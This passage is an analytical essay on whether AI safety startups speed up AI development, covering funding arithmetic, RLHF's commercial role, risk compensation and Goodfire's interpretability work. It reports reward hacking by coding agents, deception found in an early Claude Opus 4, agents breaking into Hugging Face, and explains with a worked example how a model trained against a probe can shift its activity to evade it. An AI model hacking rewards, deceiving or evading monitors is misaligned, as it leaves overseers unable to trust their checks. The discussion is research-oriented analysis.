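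Progress has sped up since then. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its tasks and cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, less than half of the seven months in the earlier data. METR then spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic and found that benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

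Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

These findings weaken the case for the proportional rule but don't refute it, because the rule also counts computing for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company whose researchers get more done with AI has a strong reason to buy more computing to test their ideas. Allowing for that extra computing reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. Tadepalli used a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, so 1% more research computing speeds up software progress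 by about 0.45%. On this view, extra spending still speeds up progress, but by less than the proportional rule implies.

The effect of money may grow again once AI does all the research, because the researchers will then run on chips, which money can buy. One forecaster expects progress at that point to be roughly proportional to computing power, with ten times as much making it about eight times as fast.

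A 2026 estimate covers the opposite case, in which a developer loses 90% of the computing it uses for experiments, AI researchers and training. The estimated slowdown in progress is about sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Progress would slow tenfold at first, then partly recover as better algorithms got more useful work from each remaining chip. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model whose inputs include a poll of researchers, and most of its uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. Epoch AI warns that existing estimates of software progress could change by close to a factor of ten if some of their assumptions were relaxed.

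Money that arrives shortly before a milestone also does little to hasten it. In another calculation with the same forecasting model, freezing the growth of computing at the start of 2027 delayed the automation of coding from 2030 to 2039. Freezing it at the start of 2029 delayed the date only to March 2031, because by then the developers had most of the computing they needed.

### A rule for small sums

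One can turn the link between spending and progress into a rule for a single startup. Suppose spending on AI grows at a steady rate g, measured as the yearly change in its natural logarithm, and somebody raises it by a fraction e this year and every year after. Spending takes ln(1 + e)/g years to grow by that fraction on its own. The increase therefore puts spending where it would otherwise have been ln(1 + e)/g years later, and any milestone that depends on spending arrives that much sooner:

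time gained = ln(1 + e) / g

For small increases, this is almost exactly e/g. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the number that links computing to the time horizon cancels out because it affects the extra progress and the ordinary progress equally.

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is roughly $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025 by Tom's Hardware's count, so the growth rate g is ln(740/410), or 0.59. If a startup raises $40 million, that is 0.0054% of the 2026 total. Dividing this share by g gives a speedup of 0.00009 years, or about 48 minutes.

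Even this requires every extra dollar to be new to AI and to reach the frontier. The extra spending must also grow as fast as total spending, from $40 million to $72 million the next year and $130 million the year after. To bring advanced AI a full week sooner on the same terms would take about $8.4 billion a year in extra spending at the 2026 level, rising every year after that.

A funding round is closer to a single payment. If progress depends on the field's total spending to date, one extra payment brings a later milestone forward by however long the field then takes to spend that amount. The four companies spend $40 million in about 28 minutes at their 2026 pace. After three more years of the same growth, they would spend it in under five minutes, so the payment brings more distant milestones forward by less.

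The rule also roughly agrees with Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks for ChatGPT. With g at 0.59, a lasting increase of 2 to 5% comes to 1.7 to 4.3 weeks, about twice his figure. As another check, if the estimate for a tenfold cut also holds for small changes, an extra 0.0054% of computing would save about 22 minutes for each year left until the milestone, or just under two hours over five years. These methods share some assumptions, but their estimates would have to be too low by a factor of several hundred for an ordinary $40 million round to bring the milestone forward by weeks.

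### Other totals and Habryka's multipliers

The $740 billion is a poor measure of spending on frontier AI. It includes warehouses and the data centres that run ordinary websites, and it leaves out every other company. Epoch AI estimates AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, but also finds that most AI computing probably does not go to frontier AI. If the total for frontier AI is smaller, $40 million is a larger share of it and has a larger effect.

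OpenAI's spending on computing can serve as a low total. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was spending about $6 billion a year in mid-2024 and $13 billion a year in mid-2025, which makes g about 0.77. If that growth continued, its spending reached about $28 billion a year by mid-2026.

| Spending that the $40 million adds to | Yearly total | g | Time gained | Yearly sum needed to gain a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
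| AI capital spending | $1 trillion | 0.59 (assumed) | 36 minutes | $11.4 billion |
| Four technology companies, 2026 | $740 billion | 0.59 | 48 minutes | $8.4 billion |
| OpenAI's computing, mid-2026 (projected) | $28 billion | 0.77 | 16 hours | $420 million |
| OpenAI's computing, mid-2025 | $13 billion | 0.77 | 35 hours | $190 million |

The last two rows show how much sooner OpenAI would reach a milestone if it received all the money and spent it as usual. Some of its computing serves customers, so counting only research would make the total smaller and the gain larger. The world would get advanced AI sooner only if OpenAI were in the lead, and a total for the whole frontier would have to include other developers' spending. The result is similar for Anthropic, which spends at least $33 million a day on computing for research and internal use, so a single payment of $40 million would cover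 at most 29 hours.

Habryka handles the same problem differently, by giving money aimed at AGI more weight than other AI money. His multiplier of three to five raises the 48 minutes to about two and a half to four hours, and lowers the sum needed to gain a week to between $1.7 billion and $2.8 billion a year. His full factor of ten between AGI research and applications gives eight hours. Applying these multipliers to the OpenAI rows as well would be a mistake, because a total that covers only frontier work already leaves out the less harmful money.

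Only part of what most startups raise reaches frontier development. If a third of the round does, as in the high case of the imaginary $3 million startup, advanced AI arrives 16 minutes sooner instead of 48. In the low case, it arrives about half a second sooner.

For comparison, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, though it objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original date. Six weeks is more than a thousand times as long as 48 minutes. Delaying one company's training run won't delay advanced AI by as much, but a frontier developer can probably still change timelines more with one scheduling decision than a typical startup can with its whole budget.

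### Where the rule could fail

Spending can't grow by 80% a year for long. If growth falls to 20% a year, the 48 minutes become about two and a half hours, because ordinary growth takes longer to supply what the extra money bought. Improvements in chips make computing power grow faster than spending, so a given sum brings advanced AI forward by less.

The rule also assumes that money becomes computing at once. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costing a few billion dollars takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory four to five, and that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing adds about a year to the delay. These delays matter most to people who expect advanced AI very soon. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a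 year. On that timeline, most of the computing that a startup's money helps to pay for would arrive too late to matter.

Habryka worried most that ChatGPT had brought more companies into the AI race, a concern separate from how much money it attracted. He thought Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing developers and would make regulation harder to pass. Another commenter replied that large companies often support rules that burden their smaller competitors, and that sudden breakthroughs might make the public more willing to regulate AI. Either effect could matter more than advanced AI arriving a few weeks sooner.

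A more serious gap is that the estimate leaves out rare, large effects. A startup might find a method that every frontier developer adopts, or release a product that changes what investors believe about AI. Using Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks for ChatGPT's effect, a chance between 1 in 840 and 1 in 210 of matching that effect adds another 48 minutes in expectation. Using Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks, a chance between 1 in 3,400 and 1 in 1,700 is enough. For a company with a realistic route to such a success, what its technology could do matters far more than the size of its funding round. The chance is probably negligible for a company that sells compliance software to banks.

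Small effects can also add up, which matters for any general norm about founding AI companies. The rounds raised by Goodfire, Alice and Vals in 2026 totaled about $330 million. If all of that money reached the frontier and recurred in proportion each year, advanced AI would arrive less than seven hours sooner by the rule. Safety startups that together added $1 billion a year would bring it forward by about 20 hours, and it would take more than 200 companies adding $40 million each to bring it forward by a week. A norm that covered every AI startup would affect far more money.

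## Whether safer products speed up AI by making it easier to sell

A safety startup can increase spending on frontier AI even if it raises little money and buys no models itself. Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to handle complaints but fears that the agent will leak account details. A startup sells the bank a monitor that blocks such leaks, and the bank then buys the agent. The developer of the underlying model earns more, which helps it attract investment and buy more computing power. The risk of leaks was a commercialisation bottleneck, a fault that keeps customers from buying AI.

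The extra spending can be larger than what the startup itself spends on AI. Suppose customers spend 7% of their AI budgets on risk and compliance, in line with Eric Ho's guess. The customers of a startup with $3 million in yearly sales would then have AI budgets totaling about $43 million. If a tenth of that depends on the startup's product, the product adds $4.3 million a year to AI spending. That is about seven times what the imaginary safety startup spent on models in the high case, but by the rule for small sums it would still speed up AI by about five minutes. Speeding it up by a week would take $8.4 billion a year, roughly a quarter of Anthropic's yearly sales at its rate in the first half of 2026.

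The one-tenth figure is an assumption. The true figure would be zero if the bank would have bought the agent anyway, or could have bought a similar monitor elsewhere. It could be much higher for a method that makes every model fit to sell, as some people believe RLHF did.

### RLHF and the success of ChatGPT

In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model that predicts which answers people will like. They then train the original model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers.

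In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka wrote that he had argued for two years that RLHF was removing a bottleneck to commercialising AI. People who thought the research was good had mostly denied this. Habryka said he might be misremembering, but he recalled Christiano reasoning that if RLHF were so commercially valuable, people who wanted to advance capabilities would already be working on it. Habryka thought ChatGPT's success settled the matter, because RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3.

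Christiano disagreed that RLHF had made much difference. He thought that imitation worked nearly as well and that cruder fixes could deal with the obvious problems, so ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate examples of good dialogue instead. He thought the chat interface mattered more. OpenAI had previously offered its models mainly to software developers, whereas anyone could talk to ChatGPT.

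Two earlier OpenAI models allow a rough test of how much full RLHF helped. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that reviewers rated highly, and used full RLHF for text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. A commenter who used the models most days noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002, but a much less clear one from 002 to 003. Another commenter found 002 unimpressive in small Turing tests and thought ChatGPT was clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out. The comparison between 002 and 003 is imperfect because OpenAI may have changed other things in 003. It also leaves out part of what human feedback contributed, because 002 had already learned from human ratings.

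Habryka thought RLHF gave developers finer control, including over the controversial remarks he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought their biggest problem was that the models behind them were much weaker. He pointed out elsewhere that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before ChatGPT and had used it for research with almost no publicity. RLHF therefore didn't create demand without a public release, though a release might still have needed RLHF to succeed.

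### The Bing chatbot

A chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023 provided some evidence. The chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Sydney showed what the best alternative to RLHF could achieve, and the result was "economically unviable". He expected Microsoft to need RLHF to fix it.

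Another commenter agreed with Gwern that Microsoft had trained Sydney poorly, but thought supervised training could do much better. Sydney often repeated itself, for example, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, although neither used full RLHF. Habryka accepted that bad data might be the cause, but offered to bet that with more supervised training alone, Sydney would still fail much more badly than ChatGPT.

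Sydney is weak evidence about RLHF, since the account of its training was a guess and Microsoft's product differed from ChatGPT in other ways. Sydney could search the web, and users planted pages for it to find. But one commenter offered a plausible explanation of why the two sides saw such different effects, suggesting that RLHF improves good answers only modestly and does more to prevent bad ones. Standard tests mostly measure average performance, while a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about the worst things it might say. RLHF could therefore matter a great deal commercially even if it barely changed test scores. Another commenter noted that its value would also vary by use, because someone who generates five answers and picks the best can ignore the bad ones.

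The RLHF case shows that a method developed for safety can plausibly help to sell AI, and that its developers may not expect this. It doesn't show that a small company's tool will have a similar effect. OpenAI built RLHF into its own model and released it worldwide, whereas a monitor sold to one bank affects only that bank's purchases. A startup's effect would be closer to that of RLHF if every frontier developer used its method in training.

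One safety researcher, in another discussion with Christiano, accepted that people are more likely to deploy systems they think are safe. But the researcher thought this speeds up AI far less than direct work on capabilities does, and argued that the same worry would also count against public discussion of AI risk, which draws attention and investment to AI too.

### What sellers claim and what buyers report

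People who finance safety products often present them as a way to increase AI adoption. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Geoff Ralston compared AI with air travel and online business, which he thinks could grow only because people came to trust them. He argued that without work on AI's risks, the acceleration that everyone wants will stall. Ralston runs a venture fund that invests in AI safety companies, so he has a reason to stress their commercial value. His view that these products will speed up the adoption of AI also supports the critics' argument.

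Another investor, Ashton Kutcher, blamed slow adoption on "tech doubt" when his fund led a $58 million round for WitnessAI, which sells security and monitoring for companies' AI systems. The LA Times' *WitnessAI Raises $58M*, which drew on information from the company, also notes that Kutcher's fund was an early investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, so the fund profits from wider AI adoption as well as from sales of WitnessAI's product.

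Doubts about AI play a smaller role in surveys of buyers. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned interviews with 3,500 firms in early 2025 for its *AI Adoption Research*. In the interviews, 71% of firms said they had found no use for AI, 60% said they lacked the skills, and only 22% cited ethical concerns. DSIT ranks ethical concerns as the most significant barrier because 80% of the firms that had them called them significant. But those firms are only about 18% of all firms, while about 44% of all firms called having no use for AI a significant barrier.

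DSIT's survey didn't list unreliability or security among the possible answers, so it could have missed them. In 100 longer interviews, firms did raise worries about data security and accurate answers, but most said their doubts had not stopped or delayed them. Some of the firms that saw no use for AI might also find one if it made fewer mistakes.

In US Census Bureau survey data from November 2025 to February 2026, about 63% of firms that didn't plan to use AI in the next six months said it didn't apply to their business, and about 22% cited privacy or security (Smith, *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*). Even a perfect privacy and security product could therefore win over at most about a fifth of these firms, and probably fewer, because firms could give several reasons. Workers seem more worried than their employers. A Gallup poll found that nearly half of workers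 who don't use AI have ethical objections or concerns about privacy and security (Jones, 2026, *Why your employees aren't using AI*). A safety tool might ease the privacy concerns but would do little about the ethical objections.

In June 2026, the UK's official statistics agency, the ONS, found that 41% of firms with ten or more employees faced no barrier to adopting AI. The rest mentioned a lack of expertise most often, and few mentioned regulation or their employees' concerns.

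These surveys count a small shop and a heavy user of AI agents equally, although the heavy user spends far more. Reliability matters more to firms that build agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed teams that work on agents. Technical performance, including reliability, was the top priority for 38% of them, compliance for 17%, and governance for 3%. Many teams deal with unreliable agents by restricting them, for example by letting an agent read data but not change it, or by having an engineer review its reports. A tool that made these restrictions unnecessary could lead an existing customer to use much more AI, and a survey of adoption wouldn't record the increase.

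The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that unreliability hampers the use of agents in many settings. Even so, AI adoption has grown quickly without much improvement in reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents had become only slightly more reliable over 24 months of new models, even as their accuracy improved. The share of British firms using AI rose from about 12% in late 2023 to 35% in June 2026, according to the ONS. Most of those firms probably use AI for simpler work, since only 7% of the AI users in DSIT's survey had agents. Poor reliability may still limit the market for agents, where many safety startups sell.

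### How safety work can make a dangerous decision more likely

Nathan Barnard argued that safety work could also backfire by raising the chance that somebody deploys a dangerous system. A developer might hold back a powerful system because it fails too often to be profitable, or because the developer's staff fear for their lives. Safety work weakens both reasons. The developer may then deploy the system when the risk is low enough for itself but still far too high for everyone else, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others.

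For example, suppose a developer plans to deploy a system only if the risk of catastrophe is below 5%. The risk is 10%, and a safety company's product reduces it to 4%. If the developer would otherwise have waited, the product raises the risk from zero to 4%. If competition would have made the developer deploy anyway, the product cuts the risk from 10% to 4%. The product lowers the overall risk if there was more than a 40% chance that the developer would have deployed without it, a threshold equal to the new risk divided by the old one. A product that removes most of the danger can therefore be worth having even if the developer would probably have waited.

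Barnard thought the outcome also depends on how safety failures work. If each improvement makes a failure less harmful, almost any research helps. If a system is either safe or catastrophic, a little research may make weaker systems profitable without making powerful ones safe. Barnard's worst case is that alignment is very hard and decision-makers don't know it. Barnard still favoured continuing the research, arguing that it is easier to stop a research programme than to start one. A reader replied that stopping is often harder than starting once people earn a living from the work. This reply applies even more strongly to a company with investors and customers.

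Economists call a related effect risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer system by taking more risks with it. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) gives a history and a simple model of the effect. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Trammell thinks RLHF may have had a similar effect by making some developers comfortable with releasing more capable models.

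In the model, a developer chooses a level of capabilities, C, after other people have done an amount of safety work, S. Its expected benefit is

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The first part is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, which decreases with capabilities and increases with safety work. In the second part, k is how much the developer prefers life without the new AI to a catastrophe. The developer does best by setting C at S − k, or at zero if S is less than k.

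Suppose k is 1 and S is 2. The developer chooses a C of 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. If safety work doubles and C stays at 1, the chance rises to 78%. But the developer now prefers a C of 3, which lowers the chance to 47%, so doubling safety work has made a catastrophe more likely. Trammell compares this to flying. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, there would be fewer crashes because almost nobody would fly.

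This result holds only if the developer gains without limit from greater capabilities. If the developer in the example could not raise C above 1, for technical reasons or because of cost, the chance of survival would rise to 78%. Similarly, once aeroplanes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced the risk of each flight.

A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* asked whether AI developers are holding back at all. If they are already going as fast as they can, safety work can't speed them up and is simply good. Trammell mostly agreed that developers weren't holding back in 2024, but he expected that to change if they could build systems that promised enormous benefits at great risk.

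Competition makes the effect of better safety harder to predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose unsafe development at every level of private risk, even when that risk could reach 90%. If real developers care as little about risk, better safety won't change their behaviour much, though people playing a game have less to lose than real developers do. Some theoretical models are less encouraging. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes how companies could respond to a safety breakthrough in ways that leave their systems as risky as before. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a model of rival states, risk compensation can weaken or even reverse the gains from safety work. These models show that the effect is possible, but a founder can't use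 them to estimate how large it is.

### Failures as a brake

In 2026 a commenter on *AI safety needs startups* objected more broadly, arguing that AI's faults, including misalignment, are an important brake on its development, and that we are in trouble once AI stops making mistakes. On this view, a tool that works well can do harm, because a new alignment technique might only let developers race harder at the same level of risk.

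Lysander Mawby, who co-wrote the essay and is building a safety company, replied that money, appeals to national security and a general preference for building things drive the race, and that developers don't justify it by pointing to alignment research. Mawby conceded that public support for a pause might be slightly harder to win if AI made fewer obvious mistakes, but doubted that this would change much. Mawby has a commercial interest in the answer, but adoption has grown rapidly even though agents are unreliable, which supports the point about money.

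The brake is more plausible for serious incidents than for everyday errors. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The post *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that this incident gave companies much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety. It compares the process to a thermostat. Visible warning signs make companies and governments more aware of the risk, so they put more effort into safety. Warning signs then become rarer, and the effort falls again. Safety work by outsiders that prevents warning signs may therefore only replace work that companies would have done later.

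The post adds that developers will pay for commercially useful safety work anyway, so an outsider who does it for them may mostly save them money to spend on racing. A startup that charges for its product saves them less. But the argument is still a problem for founders, because the better a safety product sells, the more likely somebody else would have made it. Habryka's reply about RLHF applies here too, since he thought other developers had left a valuable method unused for a year and a half.

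The post suggests that companies should not yet install some controls on AI agents, so that failures happen in public while AI is still too weak to take over. Controls would become essential once AI could take over. This requires people to recognise that point, and the post admits its timing is uncertain. It also means accepting harm to the people whose systems the agents damage, in the hope that governments respond well. Some small failures may do nothing for public awareness. For example, if a coding agent deletes one company's database, the company may just restore a backup and add a restriction.

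### Tools that find dangerous behaviour

Safety tools make AI easier to sell mostly when they fix faults customers already notice, such as leaked data, false answers and agents that exceed their instructions. A test for deception or dangerous capabilities can have the opposite effect, because it may give a developer a reason to delay a release or a government a reason to intervene. A monitor that blocks an agent's harmful actions can do both, since it makes the agent easier to sell but its records may reveal a problem that nobody had noticed.

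Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found so much deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic reported this in the system card, the safety document it published with the model in May 2025. Anthropic had noticed similar problems, which it linked to a fault not yet corrected in that version, and it released a later one. The tests gave Anthropic a reason not to release the early version, but the card doesn't show that they delayed the launch. Once Anthropic had dealt with the problem, the same findings may have made it more confident about releasing the model. Apollo was still a non-profit at the time, so the case doesn't show that a company with investors would give a paying customer the same advice.

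## When a safety tool also improves capabilities

A safety tool can speed up AI development even if it wins no new customers, because fixing some of the faults that worry safety researchers also makes a model better at its job. In reward hacking, for example, a model scores well in training without doing the task. Safety researchers worry that a model that learns to cheat in small ways will go on to cheat in larger ones. Developers also want to fix reward hacking because it means the model hasn't learned the task.

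*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the training of a language model in which coding agents had to repair a program from a bug report. Some agents looked up the published repair and copied it, so they could pass the tests without solving the problem themselves. The developers tried to close such leaks, added training examples meant to discourage cheating, and used a "hack agent" to look for remaining loopholes. A red-teaming company could sell the same search to a developer that only wants a model that is better at coding.

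In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on programming problems with a similar loophole and used monitors to penalise cheating. The monitors that were hardest to fool also tended to make the model better at writing correct programs, so the same tool improved both safety and capabilities.

Evaluations can also serve both safety and capabilities. An evaluation is a set of tasks with a way to score them. Developers need the same two things for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and is rewarded for high scores. People can therefore use a test of hacking skill to detect that a model has become dangerous or to make it more dangerous. Training on the test also makes it useless for detecting danger, because a high score may only reflect practice on those tasks.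 Vals keeps its tasks secret to prevent such training.

### What Goodfire sells

Interpretability raises the same problem, and much of the argument has been about Goodfire. Anthropic joined the company's $50 million round in April 2025. According to Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this kind of research one of the best bets for making AI understandable and steerable. B Capital led a much larger round in February 2026.

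Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said in a March 2026 interview that the company's deals start in the seven figures (The Cognitive Revolution, *Don't Fight Backprop*). A customer brings its own model, or an open one it wants to adapt, and Goodfire helps explain, retrain and monitor it. Some of this work has little to do with general AI. For instance, Goodfire studied a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease and found that the model relied on the length of DNA fragments, which suggested a new line of medical research.

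Other work makes models perform better. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* reports that a materials-design model produced about 30% more viable candidates once it got feedback from its own internals. Goodfire also advertises, in *Build AI models the way you write software*, that the internals that make a model interpretable "make it more capable".

### Choosing what a model learns

In February 2026 Goodfire proposed using interpretability to steer training, an approach it calls intentional design. Tom McGrath, its chief scientist, explained the idea in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*.

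In ordinary training, each example changes the model's weights slightly so that the model would do better on that example next time. McGrath's illustration is a model trained on many texts that do basic arithmetic in the voice of a pirate, which gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Interpretability tools can split the change that a text would cause into labelled parts, such as arithmetic, pirate speech and encouraging language. The developer could then keep the arithmetic and drop the rest, or reverse the pirate part so that the model learns from the same text to avoid that voice. Simply deleting the pirate part fails because the model learns it another way, but McGrath says that other algorithms can work.

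This matters for safety because training examples can teach a model things nobody intended. Researchers have found that training a model on faulty code or bad medical advice can make it malicious in general. McGrath imagines a second AI that reviews every example and uses a written constitution to decide what the model should learn from it. But he also expects intentional design to let models learn from far fewer examples, because an expert's written comment carries much more information than a single score. The same technique would therefore improve both safety and capabilities.

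### How a model can learn to fool a detector

The main objection to this plan concerns detectors. A probe is a simple detector for a pattern in a model's internal activity. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* introduces probes with an imaginary model that has three neurons, whose activity averages 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when the model processes the concept of a cat. A probe for cats can multiply each neuron's activity by that neuron's average for cats and add up the results. Typical activity for a cat then scores 0.8² + 0² + 0.35², or about 0.76.

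Now suppose this pattern means the model is making up a fact, and the developer penalises the model whenever the score is high. The model could stop making up facts. It could also keep making them up but move the pattern to the second neuron, so that the three neurons' activity becomes 0, 0.87 and 0. The probe ignores the second neuron, so the score falls to zero in both cases, and the developer can't tell from it whether the model has stopped making up facts.

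The developer needs a held-out test, a check not used in training, to tell them apart. Somebody could look up the facts, or use a different detector that also reads the second neuron. Many safety researchers want to save interpretability for held-out tests, and McGrath described Anthropic's plan in the same terms. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique", because a developer that trains against all its detectors can no longer trust any of them.

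Experiments support the worry but also show that the monitor's design matters. Wong and colleagues found that models often learned to evade the monitors they trained against. Models that learned to evade one AI judge also fooled three others not used in training, so a held-out test can fail if it shares the first judge's weaknesses. Better-designed monitors reduced cheating considerably, though no method eliminated it without some loss of performance.

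Goodfire tried to avoid the problem in its work on hallucinations, the false claims that language models invent. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims by searching the web. They then trained probes to predict its verdicts from the internal activity of Gemma 3, a smaller open model. When the probes flagged a claim, Gemma could keep, retract or correct it, and further probes scored how it handled the claim. These scores served as the reward in training and cost about a ninetieth as much as asking Gemini each time.

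The probes that set the reward read a frozen copy of the original Gemma, while a second copy did the learning. In the three-neuron example, the learning model would not raise its score by moving the pattern to its second neuron, because the probe reads the frozen copy's neurons. It can raise its score only by changing what it writes. McGrath said that training directly through the probe, by contrast, gives the model exact information about how to shift its activity and fails almost at once.

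With the monitor running, the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate, and its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer errors in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which made later errors less likely, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The same monitor and inserted corrections reduced the original model's hallucinations by roughly 31%, so a good part of the benefit didn't require training against a detector.

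McGrath said that when training went on too long, the model became incoherent before it learned to fool the probe. This is good evidence in the case of hallucinations, because anyone can check a fact by searching for it. The same experiment would be much harder to trust for deception, because a search can't settle whether a model is hiding its intentions. Balsam said in March that he wouldn't recommend using these techniques to make a model less deceptive, and that Goodfire was working on low-stakes problems it could measure carefully.

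### The argument over selling it

One critic described Goodfire as a company whose whole value lay in measuring misalignment and then training against the measurement. The critic expected this to make interpretability harder overall. Others did not object to the research but feared that Goodfire would be paid to help frontier developers use it before anyone knew how it would affect the held-out test.

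Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, answered the critics in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He pointed out that he and several safety organisations were already working on this. All training pushes a model towards some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and he saw no reason in principle to accept measures of behaviour but forbid measures of internals. Internals might reveal what behaviour can't, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew somebody was watching. He also doubted that interpretability was yet good enough to serve as a final test, since he didn't trust any existing lie detector.

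Nanda was more concerned about methods that regularly retrain the probe, for example every 100 steps, because training would then push the model to evade one probe after another, which might leave it hard for any probe to read. He worried least about uses that only improve capabilities, such as tidier code, since these would probably do less damage to the detectors that auditors rely on. Someone who mainly fears faster AI progress would reverse this ranking.

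A commenter replied that developers tend to adopt a useful method unless someone has already shown that it hides problems. If a startup sold a technique that seemed to stop reward hacking, the commenter expected developers to use it without checking whether the cheating had continued in a form that was harder to detect. Nanda answered that such checks are easy and other researchers would do them. He also thought frontier developers would adopt the method only for a large gain, because it would complicate their training systems. Another commenter disagreed, estimating that a basic version would take a few days to build.

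Nanda makes a strong case for doing the research, since nobody can know how risky the method is without it. His case doesn't show that selling the method is safe, and neither he nor McGrath claimed that it was. McGrath told critics that he would endorse using it in a frontier training run only after finding a strong solution to the testing problem. He suggested training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Tools that need little compute would guide training, while slower AI agents would inspect the finished model. He called this hypothetical and conceded that tools built on the same assumptions might miss the same problems, as the AI judges did in Wong and colleagues' experiment.

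### The request for a commitment

McGrath also said that Goodfire wouldn't work on self-improving superintelligence. A critic asked how that fitted with serving frontier developers, several of which openly aim to build it. McGrath thought they were very unlikely to buy intentional design. There are only a few of them, and each would want exclusive rights, so the price would have to be enormous. At that price, a developer would have good reason to build the technology itself, and Goodfire could hardly install it without revealing how it worked. Nanda agreed that selling to frontier developers was a bad business plan and guessed that one would pay at most about $25 million for the idea.

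The critic then asked why Goodfire didn't promise to have no such customers. McGrath gave three reasons. Goodfire might want to sell them monitors for models already in use, which he considered almost certainly harmless. It might also develop modest techniques that help alignment and add only a little capability. And if it ever found a method that really worked, the method would be worthless unless the developers of the most powerful models used it.

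The third reason is hard to dismiss, because a safety method that never reaches dangerous systems can't make them safer. But it also means that Goodfire would decide when the method was ready. The critic didn't trust Goodfire to judge the evidence, partly because the company had asked employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. McGrath replied that Goodfire's standard paperwork no longer included these agreements. He accepted that the company would have to earn trust through its actions, but he didn't make the promise.

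The critic still did not understand how investors expected to profit without frontier developers, and thought that one of those developers might eventually buy the company. Goodfire's own statements did little to clarify this. In its funding announcement, Goodfire invited partners who were building "high-stakes or frontier systems", and its older mission, as described in March 2025, was to "thoughtfully design superintelligent AI" (Goodfire).

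Events since then have favoured the critic's forecast over McGrath's. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, and in November 2026 it agreed to let Goodfire's researchers analyse its models during training runs. The market McGrath thought unlikely therefore exists in some form, so the missing commitment matters more than it seemed to in February. The agreement doesn't mean Goodfire broke its word, because analysing a model during training is different from choosing what it learns.

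### What Goodfire has released since

In June 2026 Goodfire published a method for predicting, before training starts, what a dataset will teach a model. It identifies which concepts become active as the model processes the data and traces the unwanted ones to particular examples. A developer can use it to find examples that would make a model dishonest, or examples that would make it worse at mathematics.

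Goodfire then launched Silico, an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model for $1,000 a month. Balsam described it in August in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Goodfire's staff spent a day trying it out and produced cybersecurity guardrails and detectors for biological risk, and also models with half their parameters removed and no loss of performance. One customer, Prime Intellect, uses Silico to automate post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Another user edited a model's weights to rescue a training run that had collapsed.

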